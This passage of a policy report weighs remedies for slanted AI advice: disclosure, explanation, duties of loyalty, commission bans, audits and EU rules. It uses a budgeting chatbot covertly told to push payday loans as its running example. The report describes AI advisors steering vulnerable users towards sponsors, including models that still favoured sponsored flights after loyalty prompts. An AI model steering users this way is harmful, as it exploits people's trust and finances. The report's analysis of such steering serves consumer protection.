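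Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend asking for consent that users can withdraw, and telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. The woman could not learn from such a notice whether her setting had changed the ranking or only the wording. She could check by reversing the setting and asking again in a new conversation. If the loan stayed first and only the reasons for it changed, the app would be using her values to sell the loan rather than to choose among her options.

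## What does algorithmic-justice scholarship say about these remedies?

Disclosure, explanation and user calibration all rely on individual users to protect themselves with what they are given. Scholars of algorithmic justice study how automated systems distribute power, benefits and harms, and what companies and governments owe the people affected. They disagree about whether these remedies can control powerful organisations. Most of them were also writing about automated decisions rather than automated advice. Susser observed in 2019 that researchers had mostly studied software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or how long someone stays in prison, and had only recently turned to software that influences people's own decisions.

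Their arguments may therefore not apply to advice, which people can ignore.

### Errors, plans and the freedom to say no

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities execute without telling him the charge. A real example comes from Washington, D.C., which began scoring its teachers with a complex, proprietary model in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and a colleague asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

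Vredenburgh argues that people in such institutions need to be able to influence the rules, plan their conduct to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and that they can't do any of this without knowing the rules. An organisation would have to explain its main rules and the reasons for them, but to keep the cost reasonable, it wouldn't have to reconstruct every decision in detail. People would also get free expert help in using the explanation.

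This right applies only when the stakes are high and the institution is hierarchical and "non-voluntary", meaning roughly that people can't reasonably avoid it. The woman with two overdue credit cards can close the budgeting app, which has no authority over her. To plan, she needs accurate information about the loan and the payment plan. She doesn't need to know the chatbot's rules, because she doesn't have to satisfy them as a loan applicant has to satisfy a bank's criteria. The argument about mistakes applies more directly, since the chatbot may have misread her income and so recommended the wrong thing.

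The argument is stronger when advice is hard to avoid. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it unavoidably exercises manipulative power. A budgeting app with a hidden instruction wouldn't qualify if its user could easily switch to one without it, but switching would achieve little if most apps had similar instructions.

Vredenburgh also suggests that AI systems could sometimes serve as the free experts. If a welfare office replaced its caseworkers with a chatbot that explained refusals and suggested next steps, claimants would be free to ignore its advice, but many would have nobody else to ask. The advice would in practice be part of the institution that decided their claims, and they would have nearly as strong a case for having the advice explained as for having the refusal explained.

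Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to an explanation even of decisions. If they are correct, Vredenburgh's argument can't support a right to have advice explained either.

### Trust and the use of personal data

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge argue that users' consent to data collection is incomplete, because a company that uses machine learning often can't predict everything it will later do with the data. Users therefore have to trust the company about later uses. They argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives users an assurance that nothing else can. The company would owe a "remedial" explanation to people it had harmed or wronged, and an "updating" explanation to people deciding whether to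 opt out.

This argument suits advice better than Vredenburgh's because it depends on how a company uses data, even if the company makes no decision about anyone. Kim and Routledge apply it to targeted advertising. In 2019, Facebook began telling users who clicked "Why am I seeing this ad?" that, for instance, a particular organisation had uploaded a list with their name on it. Kim and Routledge consider such explanations better than nothing but too vague to be meaningful. By the same standard, a "sponsored" label on the payday loan would be inadequate. The woman told the app about her debts to get help with a budget, so the operator would also have to explain how it had used that information to promote lenders.

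A chatbot that recommended payday loans to everyone would be slanted even if it used no one's data in an unexpected way. Using explanations to create trust is also risky. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. A company's willingness to explain itself is a reason to trust it only if the company would face consequences for a false or incomplete explanation.

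### Explanation as a check on power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on the public's need to control those who have power over it. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options or attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. By this definition, an AI advisor can have power over people even if they make every decision themselves.

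Such power threatens individual freedom, equality and a community's ability to govern itself. Lazar argues that using it for good ends isn't enough to make it acceptable. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, and the public must be able to check that both are true, which requires explanations.

Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter wardens at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither of you can show that the order carries any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens any authority.

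On this view, organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, including people who have never used the system. An explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the organisation is using its power properly, which doesn't require technical detail about the model. If publishing the details would let people game the system, elected representatives could examine them on the public's behalf.

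Lazar's strictest requirements apply to power that governs people by setting and enforcing the norms of an institution. A single budgeting app hardly does that, but a provider whose model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people comes closer, and Lazar treats a chatbot's decisions about which requests to refuse as a form of governing. With the now outdated GPT-4, outsiders couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter. Lazar welcomed Anthropic's publication of a constitution for Claude but noted that how Claude applied it was still opaque.

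When a system affects each person slightly but the public greatly, Lazar considers explaining the whole system more urgent than giving each person an individual explanation. The woman with the credit cards might never learn why the chatbot gave her that reply, but the public would learn how often the app sent people who were behind on their payments to payday lenders.

One objection to requiring explanations is that people accept medical treatments that work for unknown reasons. Lazar replies that this is sensible because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. These conditions are a useful test for an AI advisor that can't explain itself. A budgeting app that earns fees from lenders fails at least the last condition.

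### Why seeing may not be enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object that people often equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that information may give people no power to change anything. If a company reveals a harmful practice and continues it, the public may only become more cynical.

Advice is a partial exception, because someone who learns of a sponsor can refuse the recommendation. But the woman's refusal wouldn't help the next person in arrears who opened the app. People can also see a system's instructions without understanding its behavior. For example, Grok 4's published prompt didn't show why the model looked up Elon Musk's opinions.

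Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm* that legal rights to explanation burden the people they are meant to protect, few of whom have the time, money or expertise to use them. They feared that the search for such a right in the GDPR would be "at best distracting" and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy", which they describe in a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), as an illusion of a remedy. They see more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including the rights to have data deleted or moved elsewhere, and companies' duties to design for privacy and assess risks in advance.

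This objection is even stronger for advice than for decisions. A borrower rejected by a bank knows that something went wrong and has a reason to ask why. Someone who has followed slanted advice may be grateful for it. She would ask for an explanation only if she already suspected the advisor, and undue influence often works by preventing that suspicion.

Andrew Selbst, who had defended a right to explanation in the GDPR, wrote with Solon Barocas in "The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" (2018) that even an accurate explanation of how a model turns inputs into outputs doesn't settle whether anyone should use it that way. To judge that, people need to know why its developers chose a particular goal, what data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document these choices.

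Their point applies fully to advice. Suppose the chatbot told the woman that it had recommended a payday lender because the operator had instructed it to. This explanation would be faithful, but it would not justify steering people in arrears towards expensive loans.

Vredenburgh defends explanation, but requires organisations to give the reasons for their rules as well as the rules themselves. Lazar argues that a justification isn't sufficient either, because an organisation can give good reasons for a decision without revealing how it made the decision or whether it had the right to. In the payday loan example, the operator might say that fast credit helps people avoid late fees, without mentioning that it chose its lenders by the size of their commissions.

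Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that telling people what would have changed a decision is itself a kind of advice. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system telling parents they could keep their child if they gave up alcohol or moved to a new home. This would help the parents get what they want. It would also give the state more power over their private lives, because they would have little choice but to comply and no way to judge whether the suggestion made sense. Whoever chose which changes to suggest could also steer what people do.

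The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such explanations may satisfy the GDPR. If they do, the legal remedy for opaque decisions could create a new opportunity for undue influence. Pamuk would instead have governments publicly justify how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens, using standards that citizens have set through politics.

### One conversation or a structure of power?

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that critics of online influence pay too much attention to what happens to each user. They examine "automated influence", in which companies use AI to analyse people's data and target them with advertisements, products or other content to change their behaviour. They consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and in each case find a single user's complaint weaker than the complaint against the overall system.

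Refusing consent does little to protect one person's privacy, because a company can train a model on data from perhaps a fifth of a population and then infer sensitive facts about the rest from the few details they can't avoid sharing. Benn and Lazar are more worried that companies have an incentive to record ever more of everyone's life, which lets a few organisations watch everybody else.

The complaint about exploitation is also weak when applied to one person, whose data are worth almost nothing alone. Benn and Lazar compare one person's data to a single piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle that has many duplicates of each piece and is expensive to assemble. Free access to a search engine may be a fair exchange for that piece. But users as a group supply something extremely valuable, and the companies alone decide how to use the money, knowledge and power it produces.

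Benn and Lazar's argument about manipulation matters most for AI advisors. A targeted advertisement seldom changes any one person's behaviour, so most users have only a minor complaint. Across a population, however, small chances can add up to a large effect, which they call "stochastic manipulation". Suppose 10 million voters consult an advisor about a referendum, and it persuades one in 200 of them to switch from No to Yes. Those 50,000 switches would change the margin by 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. Benn and Lazar think the main wrong is that a few people hold such power over everyone else. Even unsuccessful manipulation can do damage, because citizens who suspect that others are under someone's control stop trusting public debate.

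They were writing mainly about advertisements and social media feeds, which they judged to have little effect on individuals. That judgement holds for only some uses of chatbots. The covert political campaign tested by Velez and colleagues had so little effect that it could matter only across a large population. But in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored title as those who used a search page. People who seek advice when they have a lot to lose, like the woman who has to repay the whole payday loan herself, can each have a serious complaint, whatever happens to society as a whole.

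Benn and Lazar also warn that a large platform could make privacy choices easier by managing them for everyone, but would become more powerful by doing so. User calibration has the same drawback, because a provider that stored the values of millions of users would gain power too. They also think that treating these problems as matters of personal choice discourages people from acting together. For example, the woman could set the app never to show her payday loans, but the operator's instruction would still apply to everyone who hadn't changed that setting.

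Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, give more weight to individuals' claims. Their central value is autonomy, the ability to run one's life by one's own values. One of their cases is Catherine Taylor, who was turned down for a job after a background check confused her with another woman of the same name. They argue that people like her have a claim to information that would help them act or understand what has happened to them.

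The claim to understanding gives people a better reason to demand an explanation of advice than Vredenburgh's argument does, because it doesn't depend on whether they could have ignored the advice. Even after signing for the loan, the woman might still want to know whether she had simply made a bad choice or somebody had steered her into it. The answer would affect how much she blamed herself and whether she trusted the app again.

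Rubel and colleagues also describe "agency laundering", in which people use an automated system to obscure their responsibility for something morally suspect. An operator would do this if it told its chatbot to promote payday lenders and then blamed the AI for recommending them. Purpose disclosure would make that excuse much harder to use.

The two accounts are compatible, since Rubel and colleagues also worry about technology that undermines democracy. But the accounts differ on what makes a remedy successful. Benn and Lazar would still object if every user received a perfect explanation but a few companies kept their power over public opinion. On the autonomy-based account, the woman would still have a complaint if nobody told her why she had received that advice, even if those companies were under firm democratic control.

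### Who benefits from notices and settings?

Knowing that something is wrong helps people only if they can act on it. Vredenburgh tells the story of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most applicants with the same information but no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing.

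The remedies for undue influence take different amounts of effort to use. A banner takes a few seconds to read, while an explanation can take weeks to get and may be hard to understand. To choose useful settings, people have to know what matters to them and roughly what their options are. How much a remedy helps also depends on the user's alternatives. A user with savings can respond to a "sponsored" label by waiting a week, but someone with a debt collector on the phone may feel she has to take the loan anyway.

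A remedy can therefore reduce the average harm while making its distribution less fair. In the flight-booking tests by Maier and colleagues, users could avoid nearly all sponsored recommendations by asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight. If only the better-informed half of users did this, the average rate would fall by about half, but everyone else would get as many sponsored recommendations as before. The better-informed users would also have less reason to complain, although they are the most able to. The gap could be even wider for models that promote sponsors more to poorer users, as some did in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

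Publishing more technical detail might not help. Pamuk argues that such detail gives far more power to AI experts from private companies than to ordinary citizens or government officials, because hardly anyone but those experts can interpret it.

Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to reduce this inequality, as caseworkers do for people claiming benefits and legal aid does for defendants. An expert who handles many cases could also notice patterns that individual clients would miss, such as the same personality test rejecting one applicant after another. A free debt counsellor would probably help the woman with the credit cards more than any explanation of the chatbot, because the counsellor could tell her about the payment plan.

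### When one person's right helps others

Individual rights can protect people who never use them, if the people who use them share what they learn. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Journalists, courts and campaign groups can be that audience, but they need evidence, and individual users are often the only people who can get it.

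In 2018, the civil-society groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany ran a campaign called OpenSCHUFA, which encouraged people to request their own records from the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donated records and found people with poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them. The donors weren't a representative sample, so the records couldn't show how common this was. But a person who saw only their own unexplained score could not have known that others had the same problem.

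Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how much explaining a single rule can achieve. An automated system demanded repayments from people it calculated had been overpaid benefits. Vredenburgh explains that it spread their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have been earning A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without an explanation of their own case. Lazar adds that a class action against the government exposed the averaging as a rule the system should not have applied. Robodebt is weaker evidence for an individual right to an explanation than the SCHUFA campaign, because neither Vredenburgh nor Lazar credits the discovery to anyone's use of such a right.

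Users of AI advisors could pool their conversations in the same way. If 1,000 people in arrears donated their chats with the budgeting app, researchers could count how often it recommended payday lenders and compare that with how often it did so for people who weren't in arrears. Donors wouldn't have to suspect anything, which partly answers the objection that unduly influenced people rarely ask for explanations. The chats wouldn't reveal the operator's fees or its instructions, but they could give a journalist or regulator a reason to ask about them. Finding enough donors might be hard, because a conversation about debt can reveal much more about someone's life than a credit score.

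## Would duties of loyalty, audits or bans work better?

The main alternatives to disclosure, explanation and user calibration put the burden on companies. A duty of loyalty would forbid the operator of a budgeting chatbot to slant it towards payday lenders, so the woman with two overdue credit cards would not have to discover the slant herself. Audits would let outsiders check whether the operator obeyed, and bans would rule out particular techniques or payments.

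### What loyalty would require

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to put the advised person's interests before one's own or a third party's. Lawyers and many financial advisers owe it to their clients.

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposed extending duties of loyalty to AI assistants, when the best known were Siri and Alexa. Designers of a loyal assistant would remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn its maker money. The assistant would have to disclose any remaining conflict prominently, explain its decisions and protect users' data. Users or auditors could inspect its goals and criteria. Preferably, users could also adjust trade-offs between, say, price, speed and privacy.

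This list includes disclosure, explanation and user calibration, but only alongside the removal of conflicts of interest. Aguirre and his colleagues doubt that disclosure would be enough without it, because companies would either bury the notices in their terms of use or show them so often that people ignored them.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, turn the idea into a legal proposal for AI agents. The duty would fall on both the provider and the operator, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They would have four obligations:

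- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- not to steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests
- to use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- to get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

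The second obligation goes furthest beyond disclosure. It could cover a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

The proposal applies only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. An agent that takes out a loan for the woman would be covered, but a chatbot that only recommends one might not be. This is a large gap, because human advisers can owe loyalty even when the client makes every decision. American courts are unlikely to create the duty themselves, so Congress would have to legislate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would forbid agents to benefit their providers to the user's detriment.

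Telling a model to be loyal does not guarantee loyal recommendations. When Maier and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to put the customer's interests first, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials. A duty of loyalty would therefore have to cover the advisor's recommendations as well as its instructions.

### What financial regulation adds to disclosure

Financial regulators have long dealt with advisers who earn more from some recommendations than others, and many no longer rely on disclosure alone. Regulation Best Interest, an American rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to disclose conflicts of interest and to limit the incentives those conflicts give their staff. It also bans sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.

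Some countries ban the payments themselves. Since the end of 2012, British financial advisers have had to charge their clients instead of taking commission from the companies whose investment products they recommend. EU law has applied a similar ban since 2018, but only to investment advisers who call themselves independent. Other advisers can take commission if they disclose it and it improves the service.

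A British rule about debt advice is closer to the payday loan case. Debt packagers advised people who were behind on their payments and earned fees by referring them to companies that arrange formal debt settlements. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, found that some of these firms appeared to have manipulated customers' details so that the customers qualified for the options that paid the firms fees. It banned those referral fees in 2023. The ban covers debt settlements, not payday loans, but the same reasoning applies, since an operator that earns nothing from lenders has much less reason to promote them.

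Some evidence suggests that such rules work on human advisors. A 2014 review for the FCA found that after the commission ban, sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or none. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers who handle retirement accounts. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of high-expense variable annuities, a type of retirement investment, fell by 52% after the rule was issued. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

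These studies measured what real clients bought, so they are more informative than an experiment with a book or a dollar at stake. But the rules changed the pay and legal risks of human sellers. A chatbot isn't paid, so a similar rule would work only if it led the operator to change the chatbot. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the software they use to guide investors. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

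### Whose interests, and how to prove a breach

The operator is the provider's paying customer, and providers generally train their models to give operators' instructions priority over users' preferences. A duty of loyalty to users would reverse that order when the two conflict. Some operators could fairly object that people expect an airline's own chatbot to sell that airline's flights, much as they expect a shop assistant to sell what is in the shop. Lawmakers could borrow the EU's distinction between independent and other financial advisers, and require full loyalty only from AI advisors that present themselves as neutral or as working for the user. The duty would cover the budgeting app, since it offers to help the woman with her money.

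Loyalty to a user can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally books an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues suggest letting users decide how much weight the assistant gives other people's interests, above a required minimum.

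A breach is hard to prove because a person's interests often conflict. The woman wants to stop the debt collector's calls and to pay as little as possible, and a court can't easily say which matters more. Aguirre and colleagues therefore separate clear disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the company a kickback, from advice that merely could have served the user better. A law could start by covering recommendations that earn kickbacks.

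A duty of loyalty could also shift the burden of proof to the stronger party, as English courts sometimes do in cases of undue influence. An operator paid a fee by a payday lender would then have to show that its chatbot would have recommended the loan without the fee. The operator is much better placed to test this than the borrower, because it can run the chatbot with and without the instruction to recommend the loan.

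Even so, few users would sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that this kind of steering is designed to be invisible and usually does each person little harm. They conclude that lawsuits alone would not hold companies to account.

### Could free services survive?

A strict duty of loyalty would threaten services that depend on commissions. Aguirre and colleagues would tie a company's income to people's use of the assistant rather than to what it does for them. Apple, for instance, could include the cost of a loyal Siri in the price of an iPhone, and other companies could charge a subscription. Aguirre and colleagues admit that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them.

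Britain's experience with financial advice lends some support to this worry. Fewer than one adult in ten gets regulated financial advice each year, and some advisers stopped serving clients with small savings after the commission ban. The loss of access might be smaller with AI advisors, because an extra chatbot conversation costs far less than an hour with a human adviser. A loyalty rule could also permit ads that appear in a separate box and don't influence the answer, which is how most providers describe their ads. The operator would still profit from keeping users in the app longer, but it would lose its direct reason to put a payday loan first.

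A free service can also cost more than a paid one. If the woman borrowed $300 for two weeks at $15 per $100, she would pay a $45 fee, and another $45 each time she delayed repayment by two weeks. A few months of a budgeting subscription would probably cost less.

### Audits and the operator's word

Without an audit, users have to trust that the operator's disclosures are true. This problem grows as disclosure becomes more effective, because an operator then stands to lose more by disclosing honestly.

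Suppose 10,000 people in arrears use the budgeting app each month, 5% of them take a payday loan, and each loan earns the operator $100. The operator then earns $50,000 a month from these loans. If an honest disclosure halved the number of loans, much as it halved the political chatbot's influence in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the operator would lose $300,000 a year. If a regulator had a one-in-ten chance of catching a false disclosure in any year, the fine would have to exceed $3 million for honesty to be cheaper. More frequent audits would reduce the fine needed.

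Outsiders can carry out the simplest kind of audit without the company's help. They pose as users, ask the same questions many times while changing one detail, such as whether the user is behind on payments, and compare the recommendations. In most of the tests described in earlier sections, by contrast, Wu, Maier and their colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves, so they learned what models do when an operator gives a certain instruction but not how many operators give it.

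Such an audit can miss a slant that appears only under certain conditions. If the app promoted lenders in one conversation in 50, an auditor who held 100 test conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no promotion. With 300 conversations, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. An operator could also try to recognise the testers and treat them better, as Volkswagen did with software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

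Inspectors with legal powers could read the operator's instructions to the model, its contracts with lenders and a sample of real conversations. An operator might change its prompt before an inspection, but the law could require it to log every version and record which one was used for each reply. When the operator uses a provider's model over the internet, the provider receives the prompt with each request and could keep a second copy for comparison. The provider could not do this if the operator ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Inspectors would also need to remove names and other private details, because the logs would contain information about people's debts.

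The inspector could then check the disclosure against the records. If the operator told users that its purpose was "helping you explore your options", an instruction to mention lenders would show that the statement was incomplete. The inspector would still need to run test conversations, because a slant from training would not appear in any instruction.

Audits of other AI systems have had mixed results. An audit published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018 found that face-analysis software from three companies misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three companies had greatly reduced those errors, while two companies that the first audit had not covered had high error rates. New York City's law on hiring software, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing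 in July 2023, was less successful. It requires employers to publish bias audits, but Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gave employers so much discretion over whether it applied to them that the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU already bans some manipulation by AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

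A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require deception, but the harm must again be significant. Both bans apply if distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't avoid them by saying it never intended the result.

The harm threshold excludes most of the slanted advice in this report. Someone who buys a sponsored novel has not suffered significant harm, and someone who pays too much for a flight may not have either. The woman has a better case, especially under the ban on exploiting vulnerability. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 give the example of an AI system that targets people in a dire financial situation with advertisements for predatory financial products. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot materially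 distorted her behaviour and that the loan was likely to harm her significantly. The preamble to the Act also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, so the operator could argue that it had only advertised a legal product.

Political advice is even harder to fit under the ban. A chatbot that persuaded one voter in 200 to switch sides could decide a referendum, but it is unclear what significant harm each voter, or voters as a group, would have suffered.

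### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) refers to a timetable on which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

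Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply to every trader with an online interface, while the similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

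The budgeting app has an online interface, and Article 10 seems to cover financial services, because it would absorb an existing rule on how companies design interfaces for selling them. It is less clear whether a chatbot's words count as part of the interface. The ten designs that the act would ban outright include fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse an offer, which are features of screens more than of advice. If a court decided that a chatbot's words don't count, the woman would have to rely on the older rules against misleading and aggressive practices, which the act would keep.

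The draft also leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which might have helped her. The Commission favoured such a ban in its impact assessment, but Article 12 covers only advertising based on profiles of minors or on especially sensitive data, which include health and political opinions but not debt.

Scholars and campaigners differ on how well the draft EU Digital Fairness Act treats vulnerable consumers. The draft recognises that a misfortune can make consumers vulnerable if it is grave enough to impair their judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can cause vulnerability. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*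 (2026) that this threshold is too high, since ordinary financial pressure or exhaustion can change how someone responds to selling. Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that the act would mostly make companies let users switch off addictive features, including certain AI interactions, although the Commission had considered turning such features off by default.

### Rules for agents that buy things

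Article 26 deals more directly with AI agents, covering software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, some or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

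Requiring an agent to disclose a conflict of interest and ask before buying is a weak form of loyalty, because the agent could still propose the worse product. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the book shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored title. The rule might work better through its effect on companies. An agent paid by subscription could complete purchases without interrupting the user, while one paid by commission would have to stop and ask every time. If users disliked the interruptions, operators would have a reason to give up commissions.

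The rule would cover a shopping assistant that places orders, apparently even if the user approves each one. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš attributes that reading to the law firm Bristows. The rule would not seem to cover an advisor that can only recommend. The budgeting chatbot would fall outside Article 26 for a second reason, since the article excludes financial services.

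### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Who must act | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Slanted advice that users reject once they know about the slant | Operator, then user | Labels did little; revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence in one experiment |
| Explanation | Bad advice whose faults users can check | Operator or provider, then user | Reasons alone rarely helped people reject bad advice; evidence they could check looks more promising |
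| User calibration | Advice that conflicts with the user's priorities | User, if the operator allows it | Exact requests nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations; nobody tested them on payday loans |
| Duty of loyalty | Advice that serves the company or its partners at the user's expense | Operator and provider, then courts or regulators | Sales of expensive annuities fell after a rule for human brokers |
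| Limits on commissions | Slants that outsiders pay for | Operator and sponsors, then regulators | British sales moved away from products that had paid high commissions |
| Audits | False disclosures and hidden slants | Outside testers and regulators | Companies improved after a public audit of face-analysis software; few New York employers published audits |
| Bans on manipulation | Manipulation that meets the legal test, such as significant harm under the AI Act | Operator and provider, then regulators | Little so far for AI advisors |

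The evidence for duties of loyalty, audits and bans comes mostly from human advisers and other kinds of software, while the evidence on disclosure and user calibration comes partly from chatbots. But these three remedies would protect people who never read a notice or change a setting. A commission ban is probably the easiest of the three to enforce, because an inspector can look for payments without deciding what was in the woman's best interest. It would not stop an operator from promoting its own loans, but a duty of loyalty would cover that.

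A ban on paying operators would not cover a lender that paid a marketing firm to write positive Reddit posts. EU consumer law already prohibits fake customer reviews, but regulators would first have to find out who was behind the posts. An operator with a duty of loyalty might have to check its sources more carefully, though it would struggle to guarantee that every page was written honestly.

None of these measures fully addresses Benn and Lazar's concern that a few companies hold too much power over everyone else. A provider could serve each user loyally for years and still be able to change its model a week before a referendum. An audit might detect the change, but perhaps only after the vote.
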